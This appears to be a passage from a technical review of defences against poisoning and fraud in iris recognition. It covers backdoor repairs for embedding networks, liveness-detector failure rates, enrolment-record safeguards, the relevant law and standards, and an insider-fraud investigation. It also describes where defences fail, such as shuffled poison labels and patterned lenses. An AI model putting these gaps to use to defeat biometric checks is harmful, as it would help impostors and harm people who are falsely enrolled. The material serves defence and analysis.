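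The attacks in these experiments ran at their standard settings, so none was designed to defeat a particular repair. But Dunnett and colleagues note that methods for finding fixed triggers led attackers to develop triggers that vary from one image to the next. Even so, most of the repairs in the paper's comparison handled the varying triggers better than the fixed ones.

### Defences for embedding networks

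Most of this research concerns classifiers with one output per person. An open-set matcher produces an embedding instead, which rules out some defences and complicates others:

| Method | What the defender needs | Use on an embedding network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | All training images and identity labels | Possible for the developer, since training uses labels |
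| Neural Cleanse and similar searches | The model and some clean images | Not directly, because there is no output for each person |
| Fine-pruning | The model and some clean images | Possible in principle |
| Retraining more layers | The model and many clean images | Possible, with labels for the clean images |

A defender could perhaps search for a trigger by looking for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of different eyes nearly identical. But FIBA, the calculated mask that Le Roux and colleagues tested, has this effect on a clean face network. The defender would therefore need a size threshold below which a pattern suggests a backdoor, and nobody seems to have established one for irises.

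Le Roux and colleagues designed a defence specifically for training embedding networks. They noticed that when a network trains from scratch, it usually learns to match triggered faces faster than it learns to recognise ordinary people. Their method, Early Identity Pruning, keeps track of how accurately the network recognises each training identity. After 500 batches it deletes the identity with the highest accuracy from the training data, and it repeats this every 500 batches until it has deleted ten. (Their published pseudocode selects the lowest accuracy, which contradicts the text and is presumably a slip.)

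The attack success rate fell to zero by batch 3,000 on all five face networks, and the networks performed about as well as those trained normally. Deleting ten eyes from the ArcIris collection would remove about 0.4% of the data. ArcIris learns a central direction for each training eye, so the method could probably measure accuracy per eye, but a network that learns only from triplets has no ready-made measure of this kind.

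The defence relies on all the poisoned data being labelled as one identity and on the network learning it quickly. If an attacker shuffled the labels, there would be no single identity to delete. A developer who starts from a network that already recognises people well may also see no difference in learning speed. Le Roux and colleagues didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it, and they leave adaptive triggers to future work.

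They also recommend training on many identities and limiting the number of images for each, which restricts how much poison an attacker can put under one label. However, even if every eye in the ArcIris collection had the same number of images, each would make up 1/2,759 of the collection, or 0.036%. The attack on Le Roux and colleagues' face network worked at 0.05% and failed at 0.01%, so 0.036% may not be low enough. Getting below 0.01% would take more than 10,000 eyes, and the safe rate might differ for other networks and batch sizes.

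They also discuss model pairing but didn't test it. The operator runs several networks side by side and looks for disagreements. At least one of the networks must be clean. In iris recognition, a matcher with fixed filters could serve as the clean model, but the operator would have to run two matchers and resolve disagreements that a backdoor didn't cause.

### Detectors that examine each image

Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, asked five commercial vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, to look for suspicious make-up, stickers, accessories or noise. They marked an image as poisoned if at least three models reported something. They tested this method on 100 images from each of three collections, two of faces and one of birds and aeroplanes. It caught every poisoned image and wrongly flagged 1.2% to 5.6% of the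 clean ones.

The test included only 37 poisoned images, so catching all of them is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%. The false alarms matter less for cleaning training data than they would at a border gate, because a developer can spare 5% of a collection. A bigger obstacle is that the method sends images to outside companies, which many operators of biometric systems could not allow. Wahida and colleagues list irises as future work, and it isn't obvious that general-purpose models would detect a subtle pattern in a near-infrared image of an eye.

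Their repair step is less convincing. It adjusts each flagged image until a classifier gives the correct name, and they report that this worked every time. But the classifier must be trained on clean data, and they say the defender has no verified clean dataset. The method also needs the correct name in advance. During training, it can use the image's label if the attacker left the labels alone, but at a scanner the system is still trying to identify the person. Software that can change enough pixels can usually push an image towards any chosen name, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the trigger has gone. The main tests don't include an attacker who knew about the voting.

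The only detector here with a result on open-set comparison, *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), comes from speech research and needs only the system's final decisions. In one test, it mixes a recording with other people's speech, which should normally change the decision but may not if a strong trigger controls it. In the other, it makes mild changes to the recording, such as adding noise or a different room echo, which shouldn't change the decision but may disable a delicate trigger. Software trained only on clean recordings then flags any that respond unusually.

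Across seven attacks on a closed-set speaker classifier, STEP's average equal error rate was 4.5%. In a test on speaker verification, which uses enrolment and a similarity threshold, it was 1.2%. The verification test covered only one existing attack, and its trigger was a fixed tone, the kind that is easiest for such detectors to catch. Wang and colleagues didn't design that attack to avoid STEP.

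An iris version of STEP could mix eye images and vary the lighting or focus. The mixing would need care, because Sharma's experiments showed that a blend of two irises often matches both people at a loose threshold. Mixing might then change the decision on a clean image as little as on a triggered one. STEP also needs 26 extra decisions per recording, which is manageable when unlocking a phone but takes a lot of computation when each decision requires a search of a national register.

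### Artificial training images

If a generator can produce several images of the same invented eye, it could supply labels that are correct by construction as well as pictures. Artificial images might also provide the clean data that pruning and retraining require, which iris developers often lack. Using them may reduce accuracy somewhat, as it did for Mitcheff and colleagues' liveness checks.

But if the real images used to train the generator contained a trigger, the generator might reproduce it, and a dishonest supplier could deliberately make it do this in a small share of its images. Inspecting 1,000 artificial images would then be no more reliable than inspecting 1,000 real ones. A developer who trains the generator on images from a known source can check that source, but one who downloads a finished generator may not be able to.

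## What protects enrolment records and the running system?

Retraining a model doesn't correct an enrolment record that holds the wrong person's iris. Most protection for records comes from ordinary administrative rules about who may enrol people, who checks their work, and what evidence the agency keeps. These controls work best when no single operator supplies all the evidence about an applicant. Liveness checks help too, but they often miss fakes unlike those in their training data. Law and certification barely address false enrolments.

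### Following a record from capture to appeal

Suppose Anna enrols at a government office, which then keeps and updates her record for years. Different controls apply at each stage:

| Stage | Control | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | An attendant watches the scan | Prints, held-up patterns, obvious disguises | A dishonest attendant, or a lens that looks natural |
| Capture | Operators log in personally | Outsiders using the station | An authorised operator who cheats |
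| Capture | Image-quality and usable-area checks | Over-masked templates | A clear picture of the wrong eye |
| Approval | A second person approves the identity (separation of duties) | One dishonest operator acting alone | Two people who collude |
| Storage | Signed records | Later swaps and edits | A record that was false when signed |
| Storage | Tamper-evident log | Hidden deletions and reversals | False entries made in the normal way |
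| Update | New proof of identity | Gradual drift towards an impostor | An impostor who already controls that proof |
| Review | Periodic audit | False records that earlier checks missed | Records outside the sample |
| Correction | Revocation and appeal | Continuing harm | Harm already done, and fraudulent appeals |

A central server needs to enforce logins and approvals, because people can alter software that runs on an office's own computer, as happened with Aadhaar enrolment. Approval by a second person also adds little protection if that person sees only the photograph and documents the operator uploaded. The approver needs separate evidence, such as confirmation from the office that issued the documents.

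Software can look for blended irises during the quality check. BioLab lists a detector that wrongly rejects 1.85% of genuine images when set to let through at most 10% of blends. At that setting, an office that enrols 1,000 people a day would have to recheck 18 or 19 honest applicants daily.

A digital signature protects the link between a template and a name. The station combines the parts of the record into one hash and signs it with a secret key:

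signature = sign(hash(iris code, mask, identity number, operator, station, time))

If someone later puts Ben's iris code in Anna's record, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. The signed data must include the mask, or an attacker could replace it to create an over-masked template. But if the operator scanned Ben's eye at enrolment, the false record has a valid signature. The key also needs protected hardware, because anyone who copies it can sign any record.

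Signatures don't reveal a deleted record, or an old one that an insider has put back after the agency revoked it. A tamper-evident log can. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it, so that

h₃ = hash(h₂, entry 3)

and a change to entry 3 alters h₃ and every later value. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the agency should regularly give the latest value to another organisation.

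Before updating a record, the system can compare each new sample with the original enrolment as well as the current record, which puts a firm limit on drift. If every stored sample must lie within a distance u of the original, and the system grants access within a distance a of a stored sample, nobody whose sample is farther than u + a from the original can get in. This limit is hard to use with iris codes. In Karakosta and colleagues' example, two people's codes differed by 0.47. With an access threshold of 0.32, u would have to be below 0.15 to keep one person from matching the other's record, but two images of the same eye differed by 0.16. The system would therefore refuse many legitimate updates, so asking for a passcode or document before each update seems more practical.

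Auditors need to call back a random sample of enrolled people and capture their irises again, using different staff and evidence from outside the system. Comparing stored images with stored templates isn't enough, because the two also agree in a false record. As with spot checks of training images, if 1% of an office's records were false, a sample of about 300 people would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

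### Why a secret template can still be false

Encryption protects users' privacy if someone steals the database. Karakosta and colleagues use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compare iris codes without decrypting them. The user's device encrypts the code and mask, the server calculates the encrypted distance, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt the result. If the distance is below the threshold, the system treats the user as already known, and otherwise it enrols them.

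That procedure does not establish the user's name. It also relies on the assumption that the server is "honest-but-curious", which means it may try to read the data but will carry out the calculation correctly. An administrator who swaps two encrypted records breaks that assumption. A properly encrypted code also doesn't show who created it, because anyone with the public key can encrypt a code.

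Other forms of template protection have the same limit. World splits each iris code among several servers so that none can read it alone, but the servers together would protect and compare a false record as well as a true one. A fuzzy commitment uses an iris to lock a secret key, which only a sufficiently similar iris can release. If the operator used Ben's iris to lock Anna's key, Ben can release it but Anna can't.

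Encryption also slows matching. Karakosta and colleagues found that an encrypted comparison took about 120,000 times as long as an ordinary one. At that rate, a one-second search of a million records would take about 33 hours on the same equipment. They suggest a two-level scheme for large searches. Encryption can make audits harder too, since even a simple check for over-masked templates needs either a decryption key or another encrypted calculation.

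### A second biometric or a document

Adding fingerprints or a face photograph makes false matches by chance much rarer, but it does little to prevent fraud at the enrolment desk. An operator who enrols Ben as Anna will usually take both the iris and the second biometric from Ben. Suppose one enrolment in 1,000 has the wrong iris and one in 1,000 has the wrong fingerprints. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in one enrolment in a million. If they always occur together, both are wrong in one enrolment in 1,000, and the fingerprints add no protection. An honest operator with the wrong form open will also record both biometrics under the wrong name.

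A second biometric helps far more if someone else captured it earlier. For example, the agency could compare the applicant's face with a photograph held by the passport office. Ben would then pass only if he resembled Anna or had also corrupted the passport record. A document inspected only by the operator is weaker evidence, because a dishonest operator can accept a forgery or record a check that never took place.

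Protection also depends on how a system combines biometrics. If it requires both an iris and a fingerprint, an attacker has to corrupt both. If it accepts either, perhaps to help people with worn fingerprints, the attacker only has to corrupt the easier one.

UNHCR and Aadhaar both take several biometrics at enrolment, which helps them find duplicates. But if one operator took them all from the wrong person, one biometric can't be used to check another. Many refugees have no document that another authority could confirm, so an interview by a different official may be the best independent check available.

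### How well do liveness checks detect unfamiliar fakes?

Anyone who wears a patterned lens or presents a print has to get past a presentation attack detector. These detectors do very well in tests on familiar kinds of fake. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) trained a standard neural network on 20,000 iris images. With the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine eyes, the network missed 0.68% of attacks.

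They then left one type of abnormal image out of the training data at a time and tested the network on that type. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, it missed 78% on average. They also recorded where people looked when judging iris images and trained networks to concentrate on the same areas. The best version of this method still missed 67%:

| Type left out of training | Missed after ordinary training | Missed after best eye-tracking method |
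|---|---|---|
| Print of an eye wearing a patterned lens | 23% | 39% |
| Ordinary print | 55% | 19% |
| Eye of a dead person | 83% | 89% |
| Patterned lens | 92% | 86% |
| Diseased eye | 94% | 90% |
| Computer-generated iris | 98% | 84% |
| Artificial eye | 99% | 63% |

The fall from near-perfect results is due partly to unfamiliar fakes and partly to the small collection used for the second test, which had only 765 images. Genuine users can also have diseased eyes, so a detector that flagged every diseased eye would shut out these patients.

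More data did not solve the problem in *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, which tested five large pretrained networks on 81,024 near-infrared images, again leaving one type of fake out of training at a time. Equal error rates ranged from 31% to 52%. For patterned lenses they were about 50%, no better than guessing. With thresholds set to accept at most 5% of the lenses, the detectors rejected 84% to 96% of genuine eyes. The lens error rate was exactly 50.00% in nine of ten tests, which may partly reflect tied scores, but the rejection rates confirm that the detectors were useless for detecting these lenses. When trained on the relevant kinds of fake, some of the same networks performed well on an unfamiliar collection, with error rates as low as 1.79%.

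One alternative is to train a detector on genuine irises alone. *Diff-IrisPAD* (Sharma, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) blurs and degrades each image, restores it with a neural network, and treats a poor restoration as a sign of a fake. The network learned only from genuine irises, so it should restore them best. With the threshold set for about 10% false alarms, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 30.52% across eight types of attack. If the false-alarm rate stayed at about 10% in the test, the detector missed about 51% of attacks. The method needs no examples of fakes, but an attacker could still poison it by slipping fakes into the supposedly genuine training images.

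Better sensors may help more. For *SpectraIrisPAD*, Ramachandra and Venkatesh (2025) photographed each eye at five near-infrared wavelengths, since real irises and fakes reflect them differently. They trained their detector on one type of fake at a time and tested it on the other seven. It missed an average of 8.9% to 37.0% of the unfamiliar fakes, depending on the training type, and wrongly rejected at most 4.9% of genuine images. CLIP, a general-purpose image network tested for comparison, missed every fake in four of the eight tests. The result is promising but rests on only 40 genuine eyes, 12 of them in the test set. Six of the eight types of fake were coloured lenses, so an unfamiliar fake was often a lens of another colour.

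A commercial detector from Dermalog did much better in the 2025 LivDet-Iris competition, catching modern patterned lenses with 99.99% accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition*. That figure is hard to compare with the others without a false-alarm rate. The model is also proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how closely the test lenses resembled its training data. The organisers found that the industry still struggles with realistic payment conditions and blended irises. Only Dermalog entered the part of the competition in which laboratory staff tried to fool a complete system.

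None of these tests measures how often a detector would accept a real eye with a small trigger beside it. The detector might reject the image as abnormal or accept it because the eye is alive. The results suggest that a detector offers little protection against an opaque patterned lens worn as a trigger unless it was trained on similar lenses.

### What the law and standards cover

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to "data poisoning" and "model poisoning". The Act uses the first term for manipulation of training data and the second for manipulation of pretrained components used in training.

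Many iris systems fall outside this duty. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers remote biometric identification, but that category excludes systems used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as one-to-one verification for a phone or bank account. "Remote" identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, so a scanner that people knowingly look into may not qualify, even if it searches a whole register. Annex III separately covers many systems that identify people in migration, asylum and border control, so an iris watch-list at a border would probably be included.

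The exclusion leaves a gap for template poisoning, because a one-to-one check could accept Ben as Anna if her record contained his iris. Even for high-risk systems, Article 15 mentions training data and model components but not enrolment records. It also includes a general requirement that systems resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or results. This would cover an outsider who broke into the database, but it isn't clear that it covers an operator with permission to enrol people.

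Articles 12 and 14 would also help an investigation. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires logs that show when the system was used, which database it searched and which inputs produced a match. Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

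In the United States, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides a voluntary taxonomy. It defines poisoning as an attack during training, so a false enrolment in a system with fixed filters is outside the definition. It distinguishes poisoning attacks that make a model worse overall, cause errors on chosen inputs, plant a backdoor or alter the model directly. Developers can use the taxonomy to describe threats, but it isn't a certification scheme and sets no pass mark.

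ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric information, comes closest to addressing false records. Karakosta and colleagues highlight its aims of keeping templates confidential, hard to reverse and impossible to link across databases. The standard also covers integrity, revocation and a secure link between a biometric record and an identity. Such a link prevents later tampering but doesn't prove that the record was paired with the right person to begin with.

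ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, which take place at the sensor, and its third part describes how to test detectors and report the results. The standard doesn't cover attacks on training data, model files or enrolment databases. A backdoored detector could pass its tests if none of the tester's fakes carried the trigger. Neither ISO standard provides a certification test for poisoning, and Article 15 doesn't prescribe one.

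Buyers should also check what a certificate covers. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025) reports a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 on a device from Iris ID, an iris recognition company. The test covered FacePAD, software that checks faces, so it didn't measure how well the company detects fake irises.

### When one enrolment station comes under suspicion

Suppose an aid agency suspects an operator of selling false enrolments. Its log links the operator's station to 1,500 records over six months. The agency blocks the operator's login, takes the station out of use, and copies the logs and stored images before anyone can change them. It also searches for the operator's login at other stations, since altered software may have reported a false location. It doesn't stop payments to all 1,500 people, because most of them are probably genuine.

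How much the agency can recheck depends on what evidence exists that the operator didn't create:

| Records | Number | Independent evidence | What the agency can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to older records | 700 | An iris template captured earlier at another station | Whether the update replaced one eye with another |
| New enrolments with confirmed documents | 500 | A photograph held by the authority that issued the document | Whether the enrolled person resembles the document holder |
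| New enrolments without documents | 300 | None on file | Nothing about the name without new evidence |

The 700 updates are the easiest to check, provided the agency kept the old templates. But if 1% of genuine comparisons fail, about seven honest people won't match their own old templates. A mismatch should therefore lead to an interview with different staff, not automatic cancellation. The agency should also count the usable bits in every template, which would quickly reveal any over-masked ones.

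Next, it can compare the 800 new enrolments with one another. They form 319,600 pairs, so a threshold with a false match rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 32 false alarms. A single investigation can check that many, but a national register would produce far too many at the same rate. This looser threshold might reveal one person enrolled under several names from poor images, or a blended iris that matches two people. It would also be sensible to compare the records with the irises of the station's staff, if the law allows it.

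Successful matches since enrolment do very little to prove that a record holds the right person's iris. If Ben has collected Anna's cash every month, the record will show a successful match each time. Failed attempts may be more informative, because the real Anna might have come to the desk and been turned away.

Errors are hardest to correct when the record makes an innocent person look guilty. Suppose the operator took Anna's iris, fingerprints and photograph but filed them under Ben's name. When Anna tries to enrol elsewhere, the system identifies her as Ben. New scans of her iris, fingerprints and face will all give the same result. The three matches look like strong evidence, but they all depend on the name the operator typed, so an appeal that only scans her again can't succeed.

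Anna needs a hearing at another office, where staff treat the match as the matter in dispute and not as proof. They can contact the authorities that issued her documents, look for photographs or registrations from before the suspect enrolment, and interview relatives or others who know her. If she depends on aid, she also needs a temporary card or code to collect it during the investigation. Because an impostor could use an appeal to take over a genuine record, two officials should approve any change, and the agency should try to contact the person who now uses the disputed identity.

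When the agency gives Anna a new record, it should revoke the false one for matching but keep it, under restricted access, as evidence. It also has to send the correction to every bank, border agency or aid partner that received the false identity, or Anna may face the same accusation there.
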